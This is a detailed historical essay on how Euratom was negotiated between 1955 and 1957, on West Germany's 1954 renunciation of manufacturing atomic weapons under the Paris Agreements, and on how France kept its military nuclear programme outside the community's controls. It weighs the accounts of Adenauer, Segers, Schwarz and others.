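# Euratom and the West German nuclear weapons option

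## What a bomb requires, and what West Germany had given up by 1954

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, by treaty in 1957 to develop nuclear power together. Its inspectors track nuclear material in the member states, and its Supply Agency has first claim on that material. The treaty exempts material that a member sets aside for defence. France kept a military programme outside the common system and tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, while West Germany never built one.

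Euratom is only one possible explanation for the difference. West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons, it relied on American protection throughout the Cold War, and it later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The main question is how much each of these contributed. The answer also matters for a newer idea, that states might pool the computing power behind AI models while one of them keeps a military programme outside the pool.

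### Two routes to bomb material

A bomb needs some kilograms of material whose atoms can split in a very fast chain reaction. Most states that have tried to build a bomb have found it harder to get this material than to design the device around it.

Natural uranium cannot be used to make a bomb. Only about 7 in 1,000 of its atoms are uranium-235, the kind that sustains the reaction, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. An enrichment plant uses the tiny difference in weight between the two to raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while bombs use about 90 percent. Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is in reaching the reactor level. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium has to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4 percent, and only about 167 more to reach 90 percent.

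The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which also works in a bomb. The operator removes the spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Reactors that slow their neutrons with heavy water or graphite can run on natural uranium, so a state can take this route without an enrichment plant. The plutonium best suited to weapons comes from fuel that spends only a short time in the reactor. Ordinary power production leaves fuel in for years, which gives a mixture of plutonium isotopes that is harder to use in a bomb but still usable.

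The Euratom Treaty calls plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium *special fissile material*. It calls natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium *source material*, from which a state can make special fissile material.

Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses. Enrichment makes reactor fuel, and reprocessing recovers plutonium that can go back into reactors. Many planners in the 1950s expected plutonium to become a main reactor fuel. A country that builds such plants for electricity also acquires what is called nuclear latency, meaning that it would need less time to build a bomb, whether it means to or not.

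West Germany inherited expertise from the wartime German nuclear project. *The Germans and the Nuclear Question* (Krieger 1995) recounts that the physicist Werner Heisenberg reported as early as December 1939 that a uranium bomb was possible and that enriched uranium-235 was the best way to make one. The project narrowly failed to get a reactor running in April 1945 because it was short of uranium and other materials. Almost all the physicists who led civilian nuclear research in the Federal Republic had worked on it.

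### What safeguards can show

Safeguards are the accounting, records and inspections meant to show that nobody is secretly using nuclear material for another purpose. A plant's operator reports how much material came in, how much went out and how much is on hand. Inspectors take samples, check the books against the stock, seal containers and compare one plant's shipments with the next plant's receipts. If the figures don't add up, someone may have *diverted* material from its declared use to an undeclared one.

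Material may also seem to be missing because someone measured badly. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they have to measure plutonium dissolved in acid, and every measurement has an error. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and now responsible for safeguards worldwide, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that separates 5,000 kilograms a year, measurements accurate to within 1 percent could still be off by up to 50 kilograms.

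Inspectors who may visit only declared sites will also miss a hidden one, unless missing material leads them to it. If a government openly breaks with the safeguards system, it keeps its plants and engineers, and the inspectors can do little except report the breach. Safeguards give other states warning time, and a government tempted to cheat has to consider the risk of getting caught.

### The Coal and Steel Community

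It also matters whose inspectors they are. The six founders of Euratom had already tried shared controls in the European Coal and Steel Community, created by the Treaty of Paris in 1951. Coal and steel were the raw materials of war, and the Allies had restricted German heavy industry since 1945. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under one authority, which in effect replaced controls on Germany alone with controls on every member.

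The Community's High Authority was *supranational*, meaning its decisions bound governments and firms directly, without national parliaments first having to turn them into law. It could levy a charge on coal and steel production, demand figures from companies, send inspectors and impose fines. Konrad Adenauer, West German chancellor from 1949 to 1963, saw accepting such supervision as a way to gain equal standing. In *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, Geppert and Löttel (2025) describe his western policy as one of concessions made in advance to the victorious powers, a description that fits the promise of 1954 well.

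### The limits before 1954

West Germany was still far from equality in atomic matters. In April 1946 the four occupying powers prohibited applied research of a wholly or primarily military nature through the Allied Control Council's *Law No. 25 Control of Scientific Research* (1947 printing). After the founding of the Federal Republic, the three western powers controlled atomic energy there under Allied Law No. 22.

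The European Defence Community (EDC), a 1952 plan for a common West European army that included German soldiers, would have replaced occupation law with treaty rules. Anthony Nutting, a British Foreign Office minister, summarised these rules in a written answer to parliament on 11 March 1954 (Hansard, 1954). Article 107 of the EDC treaty allowed the production of atomic weapons, and of nuclear fuel suitable for them, in "strategically exposed areas", which included West Germany, only if the Community's council agreed unanimously. Adenauer had gone further in a letter of 27 May 1952, undertaking to introduce laws against developing, producing or possessing atomic weapons, and against importing or producing nuclear fuel except in amounts too small for a bomb.

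The promise covered owning a bomb as well as making one, and it extended to the material needed to build one.

It never took effect in that form. The French parliament rejected the EDC in August 1954, setting off what the US State Department calls a "frantic search for alternatives". Nine governments met in London from 28 September to 3 October to find another way of arming West Germany and bringing it into NATO. The French prime minister, Pierre Mendès-France, wanted strict control of arms production on the continent. By 1 October he was complaining that a working group had left almost nothing of his proposals on production. The delegates accepted the idea of an exposed zone but could not agree on how to define it. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, then suggested that Germany itself promise not to make the arms listed in the second annex to Article 107, to satisfy the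 French parliament. The US State Department's *Telegraphic Summary by the United States Delegation* (1954) records Adenauer's reply that he could not field divisions without the best arms.

He gave the undertaking the next day. When a member of parliament asked the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, what representations had led to it, Eden answered "None" and called it "a voluntary act", according to Hansard (1954) for 25 October. The undertaking looks less voluntary in the American minutes.

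On 11 October Adenauer gave his own party a matter-of-fact account of his reasons for the renunciation. *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen* (Schwarz 1989) quotes from the minutes. Adenauer said that a hydrogen bomb cost 10 million dollars and that West Germany obviously could not build one. It had already given up such weapons under the EDC, he said, and Belgium and the Netherlands had joined in voluntarily, so there was no discrimination at all. The treaty, however, records a promise only from West Germany.

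### What the 1954 renunciation covers

West Germany made the promise in Protocol III of the Paris Agreements, which seven states signed on 23 October 1954. The agreements brought West Germany into the Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation built on the Brussels Treaty of 1948, and opened the way for it to join NATO. In the protocol, as printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955), West Germany promises "not to manufacture in its territory" any atomic, chemical or biological weapons and accepts supervision of that promise. The protocol was in force from 6 May 1955 to 30 June 2011, according to *Protocol No. III on the Control of Armaments* (1954), an entry in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty register.

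An annex defines an atomic weapon as one that contains, or is designed to contain, nuclear fuel or radioactive isotopes and can cause mass destruction, injury or poisoning through them. Any part or material "especially designed for, or primarily useful in" such a weapon also counts as a weapon. Nuclear fuel includes plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 2.1 percent. The annex excludes all apparatus, installations and substances that serve civilian purposes or scientific, medical and industrial research. Without this exclusion, the definition would cover a good deal of ordinary power-reactor fuel. A kilogram of plutonium in a West German laboratory was therefore outside the ban as long as its purpose was civilian, although that purpose could not be determined from the metal itself.

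In the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), West Germany renounced only the manufacture of atomic weapons on German territory. People often remember the promise as broader. The editors' abstract above the text in German History in Documents and Images, for example, describes West Germany as renouncing the "development, production, and use" of atomic weapons.

The 1954 terms no longer covered possession, as those of 1952 had. British members of parliament questioned Eden about this on 24 November (Hansard, 1954). He replied that NATO and the WEU would know in advance of any plan to equip German forces with atomic weapons, and that the North Atlantic Council would have to approve it unanimously. Protocols III and IV contain no such unanimity rule. Sydney Silverman, a Labour member, then asked whether, manufacture aside, Germany was any less free to hold and use these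 weapons than the other members. Eden did not answer, and spoke instead about the value of complete information. Adenauer drew the obvious conclusion in 1957, telling journalists that his country could not make atomic weapons but could certainly use them, as Geppert and Löttel report.

Krieger points out that a joint Franco-German weapon would also have been legal as long as nobody built it on German soil, and France made an offer of that kind a few years later.

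In the short run, the freedom to pursue civilian nuclear work mattered most. Adenauer told the Bundestag, the West German parliament, on 5 October 1954 that the new terms were better than those of the EDC because they permitted civilian atomic research and atomic power. Eden, however, mentioned an undertaking on civilian nuclear power, separate from the ban on manufacture, that Adenauer had given to Britain and certain other governments. Once the occupation ended in May 1955, West Germany could plan reactors, and the protocol did not forbid enrichment or reprocessing for civilian purposes.

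### The agency that was to check

Protocol IV created an Agency for the Control of Armaments within the WEU. Its first task was to check that West Germany was keeping its promises. On paper, its staff could examine budgets and statistics and had free access to plants and depots on demand. If they found forbidden manufacture, they had to report it at once to the WEU Council, which could call for an explanation and decide on measures by majority vote.

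Article X left the agency poorly equipped to control atomic weapons. It limited the agency's attention to finished weapons and their components, "and not to processes", and excluded anything destined for civilian use. Enrichment and reprocessing are processes, and in West Germany they would have been civilian ones. The agency could therefore have searched for a bomb or bomb parts, but it could not have inspected the stage at which warning is most useful. Its inspections were to be irregular tests, with no routine presence in a plant, which ruled out the continuous bookkeeping on which nuclear safeguards depend. The agency did not use even the powers it had in this field, as a British minister acknowledged in Hansard (1968) that it was not then engaged in any control of atomic weapons.

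The protocols also restricted France. Under Article III of Protocol III, once a state that had kept the right to make atomic weapons began producing them, a majority of the WEU Council would decide how large a stock it could hold on the European mainland. Britain's home territory was exempt because the agency operated only on the mainland. The 1954 rules were unequal because they barred West Germany from making atomic weapons but only limited the stocks that other members could hold on the mainland.

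### Did Dulles add a condition?

In his 1966 memoirs, Adenauer told a story that, if true, would make the promise much weaker. He wrote that after he made his declaration in London, Dulles came over and said, loudly enough for the whole room to hear, that it surely held only *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), like every declaration in international law. The phrase names a doctrine under which a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. By Adenauer's account, he answered just as loudly that Dulles had understood him correctly, and everyone else kept silent.

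Johann Adolf Graf von Kielmansegg, who attended as Adenauer's military adviser, remembered it differently. In a letter to Schwarz of 7 May 1989, he described a break in the session when Dulles came round the table, thanked the chancellor and said he understood that Adenauer must be thinking about how things would develop. Adenauer had Kielmansegg tell Dulles that he wanted his twelve divisions first and that they could talk further after that. Dulles smiled and left the room. Kielmansegg was certain that neither man used the Latin phrase on that occasion, but according to Geppert and Löttel, he allowed that Dulles might have used it at some other point in the conference.

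The US State Department's *Editorial Note* gives some support to Kielmansegg's claim that he was the only other German present, since it describes a restricted meeting on 2 October with one adviser per delegation. The Americans' 27-page verbatim record of the meeting might well omit a remark made during a break, and Kielmansegg was recalling the conversation 35 years later.

The timing casts doubt on Adenauer's account. He mentioned no reservation to the Bundestag or to his party's board in October 1954, when it would have helped him with critics. The earliest record that Geppert and Löttel find of him invoking the doctrine is from a cabinet meeting on 20 July 1956, when he wanted to reopen the nuclear question. They document the Dulles story itself in his talks with the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and the American ambassador in the summer of 1960, after Dulles had died in 1959.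 Schwarz dates the first tellings slightly earlier, to the end of the 1950s. When Adenauer told the story to an American journalist in 1963, he asked him to keep it to himself, which is odd if Dulles had made the remark to a full room. Adenauer also wrote his memoirs while fighting the NPT, which gave him a strong reason to present his old promise as provisional.

Adenauer's biographers disagree about whether he meant the promise to be permanent. Schwarz concludes that he never intended it to be final. Henning Köhler, as summarised by Geppert and Löttel, holds that Adenauer gave up German atomic weapons for good in 1954, under pressure, and that the line about twelve divisions was idle talk. Köhler also thinks it impossible that a lawyer as experienced as Dulles would have offered such an opening.

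The phrase was probably not spoken as Adenauer described it. This makes little legal difference, because the doctrine, where it applies, does not depend on anyone having mentioned it during the negotiations. The drafting of Protocol III is better evidence of what the parties intended. It provides no procedure for releasing West Germany from its pledge not to build atomic weapons, whereas the pledges on guided missiles, larger warships and strategic bombers could be lifted if NATO's supreme commander and Bonn requested it and the WEU Council approved by a two-thirds vote.

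## The negotiation of 1955–1957: how France kept its military programme out

On 26 December 1954, two months after West Germany signed away the right to make atomic weapons on its territory, the French prime minister, Pierre Mendès-France, called some of his ministers to a secret meeting about an atomic bomb. He told them that the world consisted of the atomic powers and the others, and that France should join the atomic powers quickly, not least because the German promise gave it an advantage over Germany. He wanted secret research and preparations for a bomb and a nuclear submarine. His government fell in February 1955 before reaching a final decision. His successor, Edgar Faure, spoke publicly against military use of atomic energy, but the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy commission, continued the preparations.

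Segers, in *Zwischen Pax Americana und Pakt Atomica* (2006), uses American, French and German files to trace the next two years. In his account, the French wanted Euratom to leave their own military programme unrestricted and to give them some control over the West German nuclear industry.

### What the French wanted from a community

Officials in the French foreign ministry worried that West Germany and the United States would work together and leave France behind. One of them wrote on 14 April 1955 that an association that prevented Germany from pursuing atomic work on its own could be useful in the long run. In the short run, limited cooperation, for example in enriching uranium, could benefit industrialists in both countries.

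The CEA was much less enthusiastic. Deschamps, in *Euratom and France's military plans*, describes managers who feared having to share French advances with their neighbours, and a chief administrator, Pierre Guillaumat, who thought the military programme should come first. The CEA wanted an enrichment plant in France as soon as possible and expected to get it sooner by dealing with one partner at a time. The Americans blocked this approach. On 4 February 1955 the French government learned from London that the British were ending talks on enriched uranium because the United States had vetoed nuclear cooperation with France. The Belgians would not sell France ore from the Congo at the low price they charged the Americans. The United States did offer some enriched uranium, but in small amounts, at a high price and not enriched enough for weapons.

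After that, a community looked more attractive. Five other countries might help pay for an enrichment plant and power reactors, and France could spend the money it saved on the bomb. Deschamps attributes this calculation to the CEA's management and most French politicians. The arrangement would help the French bomb only as long as the community's inspectors stayed away from the military plants. Faure's cabinet endorsed the idea of a community on 22 April 1955.

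In May the Benelux governments combined the atomic plan with a Dutch proposal for a common market. The foreign ministers of the six Coal and Steel Community states discussed both at Messina on 1 and 2 June and handed them to a study committee, which the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, soon led. Adenauer stayed away from Messina but instructed his deputy there, Walter Hallstein, to treat atomic energy as the most important item. The French delegation to the committee pressed from the start for a community with a monopoly on the trade in nuclear materials, so that every reactor operator would have to buy from it.

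At the next ministers' conference, in Noordwijk on 6 September, the French foreign minister, Antoine Pinay, took Spaak aside and told him that France would not give up the military use of atomic energy under any conditions. He added that the French parliament would never approve a community that interfered with that use. Spaak later wrote that he had taken good note of the warning. He therefore knew, before his committee finished its report, that the talks would probably fail unless France got an exemption.

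### The German objections

Jean Monnet, the French official who had been the first president of the Coal and Steel Community's High Authority, wanted a stricter arrangement for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. His Action Committee for the United States of Europe, a group of party politicians and trade unionists from the six countries, wanted the new community to own nuclear fuel at every stage of its use. As owner, the community could refuse to let any government put the material in a bomb.

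Morel (1956), in *L'Allemagne face à l'Euratom*, thought the committee's resolution looked more substantial than it was, because it bound no government. Guy Mollet belonged to the committee, but after he became French prime minister in early 1956, his foreign minister, Christian Pineau, backed away from its positions. Adenauer felt rather duped because Monnet had signed up the Social Democrats and the trade unions before approaching him.

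In October 1955 Adenauer made Franz Josef Strauss his minister for atomic questions. Strauss wanted to leave nuclear material in private hands and to work directly with the United States. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, already opposed any new community that would plan a single industry. The first clash was over a report by Louis Armand, the Frenchman who chaired the committee's nuclear group. Armand, who also coined the name Euratom, proposed a supply monopoly and a shared enrichment plant. On 4 November the German delegation refused to approve the report, but Armand submitted it anyway after talking to Spaak.

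German industrialists felt that France had already beaten them over coal and steel. The banker Hermann Josef Abs made their case in a speech in Munich that December, which Morel summarises. He accepted that atomic energy needed more capital than most European countries could raise alone, but he wanted businessmen to divide up the work. He argued that a political community would discriminate against West Germany. West Germany would have to share its laboratory results, while its partners could cite military secrecy to withhold any patent that might help the Germans break the Paris Agreements. He also saw no great hurry, because in American experience atomic electricity cost four times as much as electricity from coal or water, and West Germany was not short of coal.

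Abs had found the weak point in the French position, which was that if one member had a secret programme and the others did not, common rules on sharing information would only make the others share with it. Spaak came to believe that Strauss was resisting less for industrial reasons than to prevent France from enjoying a privileged position.

Morel also thought that if the treaty let each state keep some fissile material back for weapons, it would be very hard to shut out West Germany alone. In his view, such a reserve would undo the common authority's power to check any material at any time and in any place. He thought Bonn might even ask for an end to the ban on military work if the other states would not limit themselves to peaceful uses.

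### Why a separate American deal mattered

If West German companies could get fuel and reactors directly from the United States, they would have no reason to accept a monopoly supplier in Europe, and the French would lose their hold over them. René Mayer, Monnet's successor at the High Authority, explained this to Dulles in February 1956. He called the American refusal to sign a separate agreement with West Germany the key to Euratom.

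The West German foreign ministry prompted some of the American pressure on Bonn, which it hoped to use against other members of the cabinet. In September 1955 the foreign minister, Heinrich von Brentano, told Dulles that a clear American statement in favour of an atomic community would be very helpful. On 20 October, the day after Strauss's appointment, the diplomat Carl Friedrich Ophüls suggested that the State Department stress how little West Germany would gain from a separate deal. Four days later the acting secretary of state, Herbert Hoover Jr., told the embassy in Bonn to stop opponents of the community from using the prospect of such a deal against it. The Americans then told Strauss and Brentano in a secret note that they did not want the Germans to resist the supply monopoly. The pressure did not work at first, since Strauss still had enough support in cabinet to reject Armand's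 report.

The State Department wanted Euratom for its own reasons, to contain German nationalism and the German reaction to a French bomb. In a memorandum of 6 December 1955, its European officials warned that if integration failed, German interests could be free to exploit East-West tensions for narrow nationalist ends. Three weeks later Howard Robinson of the Paris embassy wrote that France would soon have enough fissile material to start making weapons. He thought a French bomb would put "great if not fatal strains" on relations with the Germans, and he recommended that the United States share nuclear information with a European community under strict supranational control.

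The US Atomic Energy Commission took longer to persuade. Its chairman, Admiral Lewis Strauss (not the German minister), distrusted the French and disliked what he called the socialist aspects of Euratom, meaning the supply monopoly. By 28 April 1956 he had changed his mind. He promised Monnet and Maurice Faure, a state secretary in the French foreign ministry, that the United States would give European countries more material and information through Euratom than it would give them individually.

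West Germany did sign an agreement with the United States in February 1956, the twenty-fourth of a standard type, but it was only large enough to supply laboratories, not a power industry. According to Morel, the Americans would provide research reactors and 6 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. That meant 30 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent, or 300 kilograms at 2 percent. After 7,500 hours of use, the fuel had to go back to the United States, where the Americans would remove the plutonium that had formed in it. Even this had to wait until November, because Adenauer had promised in a letter attached to the Paris Agreements to hold no more than 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235 for two years. That letter is probably the separate undertaking on civilian nuclear power that Eden had mentioned to the British parliament.

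Britain, the other possible partner, wanted looser cooperation within the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), whose members gave up no sovereignty. Many German industrialists preferred this too. In December 1955 Dulles told the British foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, that he had more hope in the six. British officials went on talking to the Germans about atomic help, which alarmed some members of parliament. Hansard (1956) records that on 18 April William Warbey asked whether anything would prevent Germany from making nuclear weapons if its industry built reactors outside an organisation such as Euratom. R. A. Butler, for the government, could only point to a statement by Adenauer, which he said "may be reassuring".

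Strauss went to Washington in May 1956 to find out how firm the Americans were. He told them that without Britain, Euratom would consist of five blind men and one half-blind man, France. He called a supply monopoly absolutely unacceptable and said he feared that Euratom would lead to socialism. Dulles replied that there was no reason why it should. The embassy in Bonn reported that Strauss had nothing to lose and everything to gain if the Americans accepted even part of his proposals, but it did not accuse him of bad faith. In June the United States concluded a bilateral agreement with France, while its talks with West Germany dragged on.

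Because of American pressure, Strauss and the other opponents of Euratom could no longer offer the cabinet a better deal from Washington after the spring of 1956, though they could still complain about Euratom's terms. The pressure didn't change Strauss's mind, and the German delegation was still fighting the monopoly at the end of September.

### The five-year moratorium

The Americans were less firm about the French bomb. On 3 February 1956 their ambassador in Paris, Douglas Dillon, warned that France might drop out of Euratom if the others insisted on a renunciation of nuclear weapons. Three days later Mayer told Dulles that France would never permanently give up atomic weapons if others had them. Dulles suggested as a compromise that the members refrain from making nuclear weapons for a limited period, perhaps five years, during which the atomic powers might agree on disarmament.

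Pineau proposed a moratorium to the other foreign ministers in Brussels the following week, on 11 and 12 February. This suited France, which was likely to need about five years to build and test a bomb in any case. A promise not to do so during that time would not delay its programme, provided that it could carry on preparing. Spaak concluded that the ministers needed a formula that did not permanently rule out military uses. The West German cabinet discussed the conference on 15 February and agreed that it would be an illusion to think the community could confine itself to civilian use. Schwarz counts the Brussels meeting among the occasions when Adenauer again had to face the problem of nuclear discrimination, a year and a half after the renunciation.

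The committee's report of April 1956 left the military question to the governments because it considered the matter too political for experts. Spaak himself then proposed a five-year moratorium on making and testing nuclear weapons in a letter of 26 April to the six foreign ministers. Deschamps dates the proposal to May 1955, which cannot be right because the committee he describes Spaak as chairing did not yet exist.

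At a conference in Venice at the end of May, the West German government agreed to start negotiating the treaties but still opposed the monopoly. French diplomats noticed that the Germans had not mentioned military equality, and concluded that Bonn did not seem to be making it a condition of joining.

The French National Assembly debated Euratom from 5 to 11 July 1956. Under pressure from its members, Prime Minister Mollet assured them that Euratom would not hinder the military programme in any way, since France would not carry out a test explosion before January 1961. The Assembly then backed Euratom by 332 votes to 181. Segers concludes that this assurance made a moratorium clause in the treaty unnecessary. The other five governments got Mollet's statement to his own parliament instead of a binding rule. France tested its first bomb in 1960, before the date he had given.

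### The Radford Plan, Suez and the French offers

On 13 July, two days after the Assembly debate ended, the *New York Times* reported a plan by Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, to rely more heavily on nuclear weapons and save money on conventional forces, especially those overseas. Geppert and Löttel put the proposed cut at 800,000 men. Adenauer imagined the Soviet Union using East Germany's 250,000 armed men, including its police, to start a kind of civil war anywhere along the border. With few troops in the country, the Americans would have to choose between watching and starting an atomic war. He wrote to Dulles on 22 July that such plans would give the Soviet Union its greatest victory in the Cold War, perhaps the decisive one. The plan also prompted his remark to the cabinet on 20 July that changed circumstances might release West Germany from the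 1954 renunciation.

The Suez crisis added to Adenauer's distrust. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company that July, he blamed the Americans, who had withdrawn their funding for the Aswan Dam at the last moment. He thought the affair showed how powerless Europe was. Max Kohnstamm, Monnet's adviser and a supporter of Euratom, wrote in August that the nationalisation had shown the danger of depending on Middle Eastern oil, and that this was an excellent background for the negotiations.

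Kohnstamm also looked for a way to bypass Strauss. He told the State Department on 11 August that he was counting on Franz Etzel, the German vice-president of the High Authority, who had influence with Chancellor Adenauer. On 24 September Kohnstamm told Etzel that every delegation except the German one supported a central supply system. Three days later Etzel advised Adenauer to move towards the French position.

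Meanwhile the French were offering the Germans military cooperation. They had been discussing joint arms projects, including an enrichment plant, and even Strauss had responded warmly. On 17 September Maurice Faure came to Bonn to talk about Euratom. Late in the conversation he remarked that the Paris Agreements did not forbid West Germany to possess nuclear weapons, and said that if political developments required it, Germany too would have to have them. Adenauer replied that he was worried about Radford and that Western Europe had to cooperate militarily. On 29 September Adenauer and Mollet announced that they would examine a European armaments community.

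Segers says only that the French suggested a certain connection between military cooperation and Euratom. He cites no bargain in which France promised weapons in exchange for a German signature. The French needed only to raise the hope of such a bargain when the chancellor doubted the Americans.

### The cabinet meeting of 5 October 1956

On 5 October the West German cabinet met to settle its position for the next conference of foreign ministers. Strauss said that Euratom was more a sacrifice than an advantage for West Germany. Adenauer firmly disagreed. He wanted to use Euratom as the quickest way for West Germany to gain the option of making its own nuclear weapons.

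Segers takes this remark from a secret extract of the minutes in the papers of Etzel and of the diplomat Karl Carstens. Geppert and Löttel quote almost the same words from the published edition of the cabinet minutes, so there is little doubt that the minute-taker attributed them to Adenauer. His meaning is less certain. The minutes summarise the discussion, and Adenauer may well have exaggerated what the treaty could do, because he was trying to win over a minister who cared about German power and thought Euratom a bad bargain. He also spoke of the *possibility* of making weapons, not of a decision to make them.

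The remark does fit others Adenauer made in the same months. On 19 December 1956, according to an extract copied by the defence ministry, he told the cabinet that the government should demand to make nuclear weapons in West Germany. On 18 January 1957 the chancellery asked all recipients of the minutes to exchange that page, and the official version does not contain the sentence. Three days earlier he had pressed the cabinet to work closely with France in Euratom, including on military matters. On 21 February he said that West Germany could revoke its renunciation of military use at any time. He can hardly have misspoken on all these occasions. Hanns Jürgen Küsters, whom Geppert and Löttel cite, reads the October remark as evidence that Adenauer wanted potential control over nuclear weapons in the long term, not merely a say in their use.

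The foreign ministry's *Bericht des Auswärtigen Amts über die Fortsetzung der europäischen Integration* (1956), dated 19 October, gives some idea of how Euratom might have helped. It summarises the cabinet's views, based on the 5 October meeting. According to the paper, Euratom's controls must cover military use in the same way as peaceful use, the exchange of information must include the military side in full, and no general staff may veto what a member reports. These demands would have removed the French privilege that Strauss and Abs resented and given West Germany information about the French weapons programme. The paper does not mention a German bomb, and a government that simply wanted equal treatment could have asked for the same things.

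Adenauer's behaviour later that month suggests he had no settled plan for Euratom. He thought the WEU might be the better framework for European cooperation, partly because it included Britain and partly because it might allow West Germany to acquire atomic weapons within the Paris Agreements. On 24 October, less than three weeks after he defended Euratom to Strauss as the quickest route, he told Erhard to sound out the British about a free trade area of WEU countries. He also had the diplomat Herbert Blankenhorn draft proposals to expand the WEU's work. Brentano quietly decided not to act on the WEU plan until the government knew where it stood on Euratom and the common market.

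In the autumn of 1956 Adenauer wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons, was willing to tell his ministers so, and hoped that Euratom would bring it closer. Segers's conclusion that he was primarily interested in getting atomic weapons for West Germany goes further than the evidence. Geppert and Löttel found no sign that he ever took concrete steps to reverse the renunciation. They also found no close study, in his papers or in the minutes of the Federal Defence Council, of whether a German weapons programme was feasible, how long it would take or who would protect the country in the meantime. Adenauer would have needed answers to those questions if he had meant to build a bomb. Schwarz's view that he had many nuclear policies, each shaped by the situation he faced, fits this period better.

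### Paris, 6 November 1956

The foreign ministers met in Paris on 20 and 21 October and failed to agree, mainly because of a Franco-German dispute over the common market. By then Bonn had already moved on Euratom. The foreign ministry's paper of 19 October accepts the principle of central supply on three conditions:

- Euratom's prices must not be much higher than those in bilateral deals.
- Users may buy freely elsewhere if Euratom cannot deliver.
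- After four years the system continues only if the Council of Ministers votes for it by a qualified majority.

Adenauer had also moved Strauss to the defence ministry on 16 October. Two weeks later he told the American ambassador, James Conant, that Strauss was now busy with other things and that he himself was ready to make concessions on Euratom. Early in November the cabinet agreed to the supply monopoly with the last two conditions and an exception for cases where Euratom's prices and terms were abusive.

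Adenauer took the night train to Paris on 5 November to see Mollet. That day French and British paratroopers had landed near Port Said, while the Red Army was crushing the uprising in Hungary. During the night his party learned that the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had threatened Britain and France over Egypt and had written to Eisenhower proposing that the Soviet Union and the United States act together to stop the war. Adenauer saw this proposal as an offer to divide the world, and noted that the White House had not clearly rejected it.

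The next morning the French seriously expected a missile attack on Paris. In Mollet's office, Adenauer said that the states of Western Europe had to unite "against America". Brentano tried to calm him but failed. Adenauer asked whether the Americans would intervene if the Soviet Union attacked France and Britain, and the French had their ambassador in Washington put the question to Dulles. An evasive answer arrived during lunch. Adenauer read it carefully and advised his hosts to call off the operation. Later that afternoon Eden telephoned to say that he had already given in to the American demand for a ceasefire. Pineau remembered that Adenauer then said, "And now we must make Europe!" Soon afterwards he and Mollet approved, without objection, the compromises on Euratom and the common market that Carstens and a French official, Robert Marjolin, had prepared.

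Segers gives the day great weight, and Suez probably explains why the two leaders stopped haggling that afternoon, particularly over the common market, which had wrecked the conference in October. But the German cabinet had accepted the principle of a supply monopoly before the crisis came to a head, and its acceptance owed more to Etzel, the Americans and the summer's alarm over Radford. The text the leaders approved also contained much of what the Germans had asked for on supply. Members could buy elsewhere if Euratom could not deliver or if its terms were abusive, and Bonn's main concession was a weaker periodic review.

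### The exemption for defence

The meeting left open who would own the nuclear material, which revived the military question. The Americans preferred Euratom to be the sole owner of fissile material, to guarantee that nobody would use American supplies for weapons. On 13 November Mollet pressed Adenauer to accept ownership on the American model. The French thus wanted Euratom to own the material, to secure American supplies, while keeping their weapons programme out of its reach. Adenauer replied two months later, on 14 January 1957, that the six should try to persuade Washington that it made no difference whether Euratom held title to the material.

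That same month Adenauer gave up the demand his foreign ministry had formulated in October. Deschamps reports that he accepted that controls on fissile material would not apply to plants involved in a member's national defence. The French would not yield, and he was determined to complete the common market. The foreign ministry had told German negotiators in its paper to hold on to the link between the two treaties and to stress how essential it was to Bonn, which supports this explanation. The link let the Germans hold Euratom back until they got a common market, but it also meant that they could not reject the French exemption without risking the common market. The talks about weapons may also have made the concession easier. On 17 January the French and West German defence ministers signed an agreement on closer military cooperation, which led to talks on joint weapons work with Italy.

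Spaak defended the outcome in Washington on 8 February. He called the decision to permit military uses unfortunate but "politically indispensable", because it was needed to win support from the moderate right in France. The American officials were unhappy about the ownership question but acknowledged that they had never made exclusive ownership an absolute condition of cooperation. The heads of government met in Paris on 19 and 20 February and agreed that Euratom would own only special fissile material, after Adenauer had intervened personally against the objections of his cabinet and the nuclear industry.

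The six governments signed the treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957. Segers gives the date as 27 March, but the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schriftlicher Bericht des 3. Sonderausschusses*, a committee report on the bill to approve the two treaties, uses the earlier date.

### Segers and Eckert on what Bonn had accepted

The historian Michael Eckert published an essay on the same negotiations in 1990, and Segers credits him with first drawing attention to how strongly the Americans influenced West German policy. But Segers emphasises the chancellor's hope that Euratom would bring him closer to a bomb, while Eckert's subtitle, "The taming of West German nuclear nationalism", suggests that the community restrained West Germany and was one more of its ties to the West.

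There is good evidence that others wanted Euratom to restrain West Germany. The French official who wrote the note of April 1955 said so, and the State Department feared what German nationalists would do without integration. The terms also fit that aim, since West Germany accepted common inspection, a common supplier and common ownership of the most sensitive material, all of which Strauss had tried to prevent or limit. But in 1955 and 1956 the German resistance was largely commercial. Strauss and the industrialists wanted privately owned fuel, American reactors and no central planning from Brussels. Euratom curbed these commercial ambitions considerably, but West Germany had no weapons programme for it to stop.

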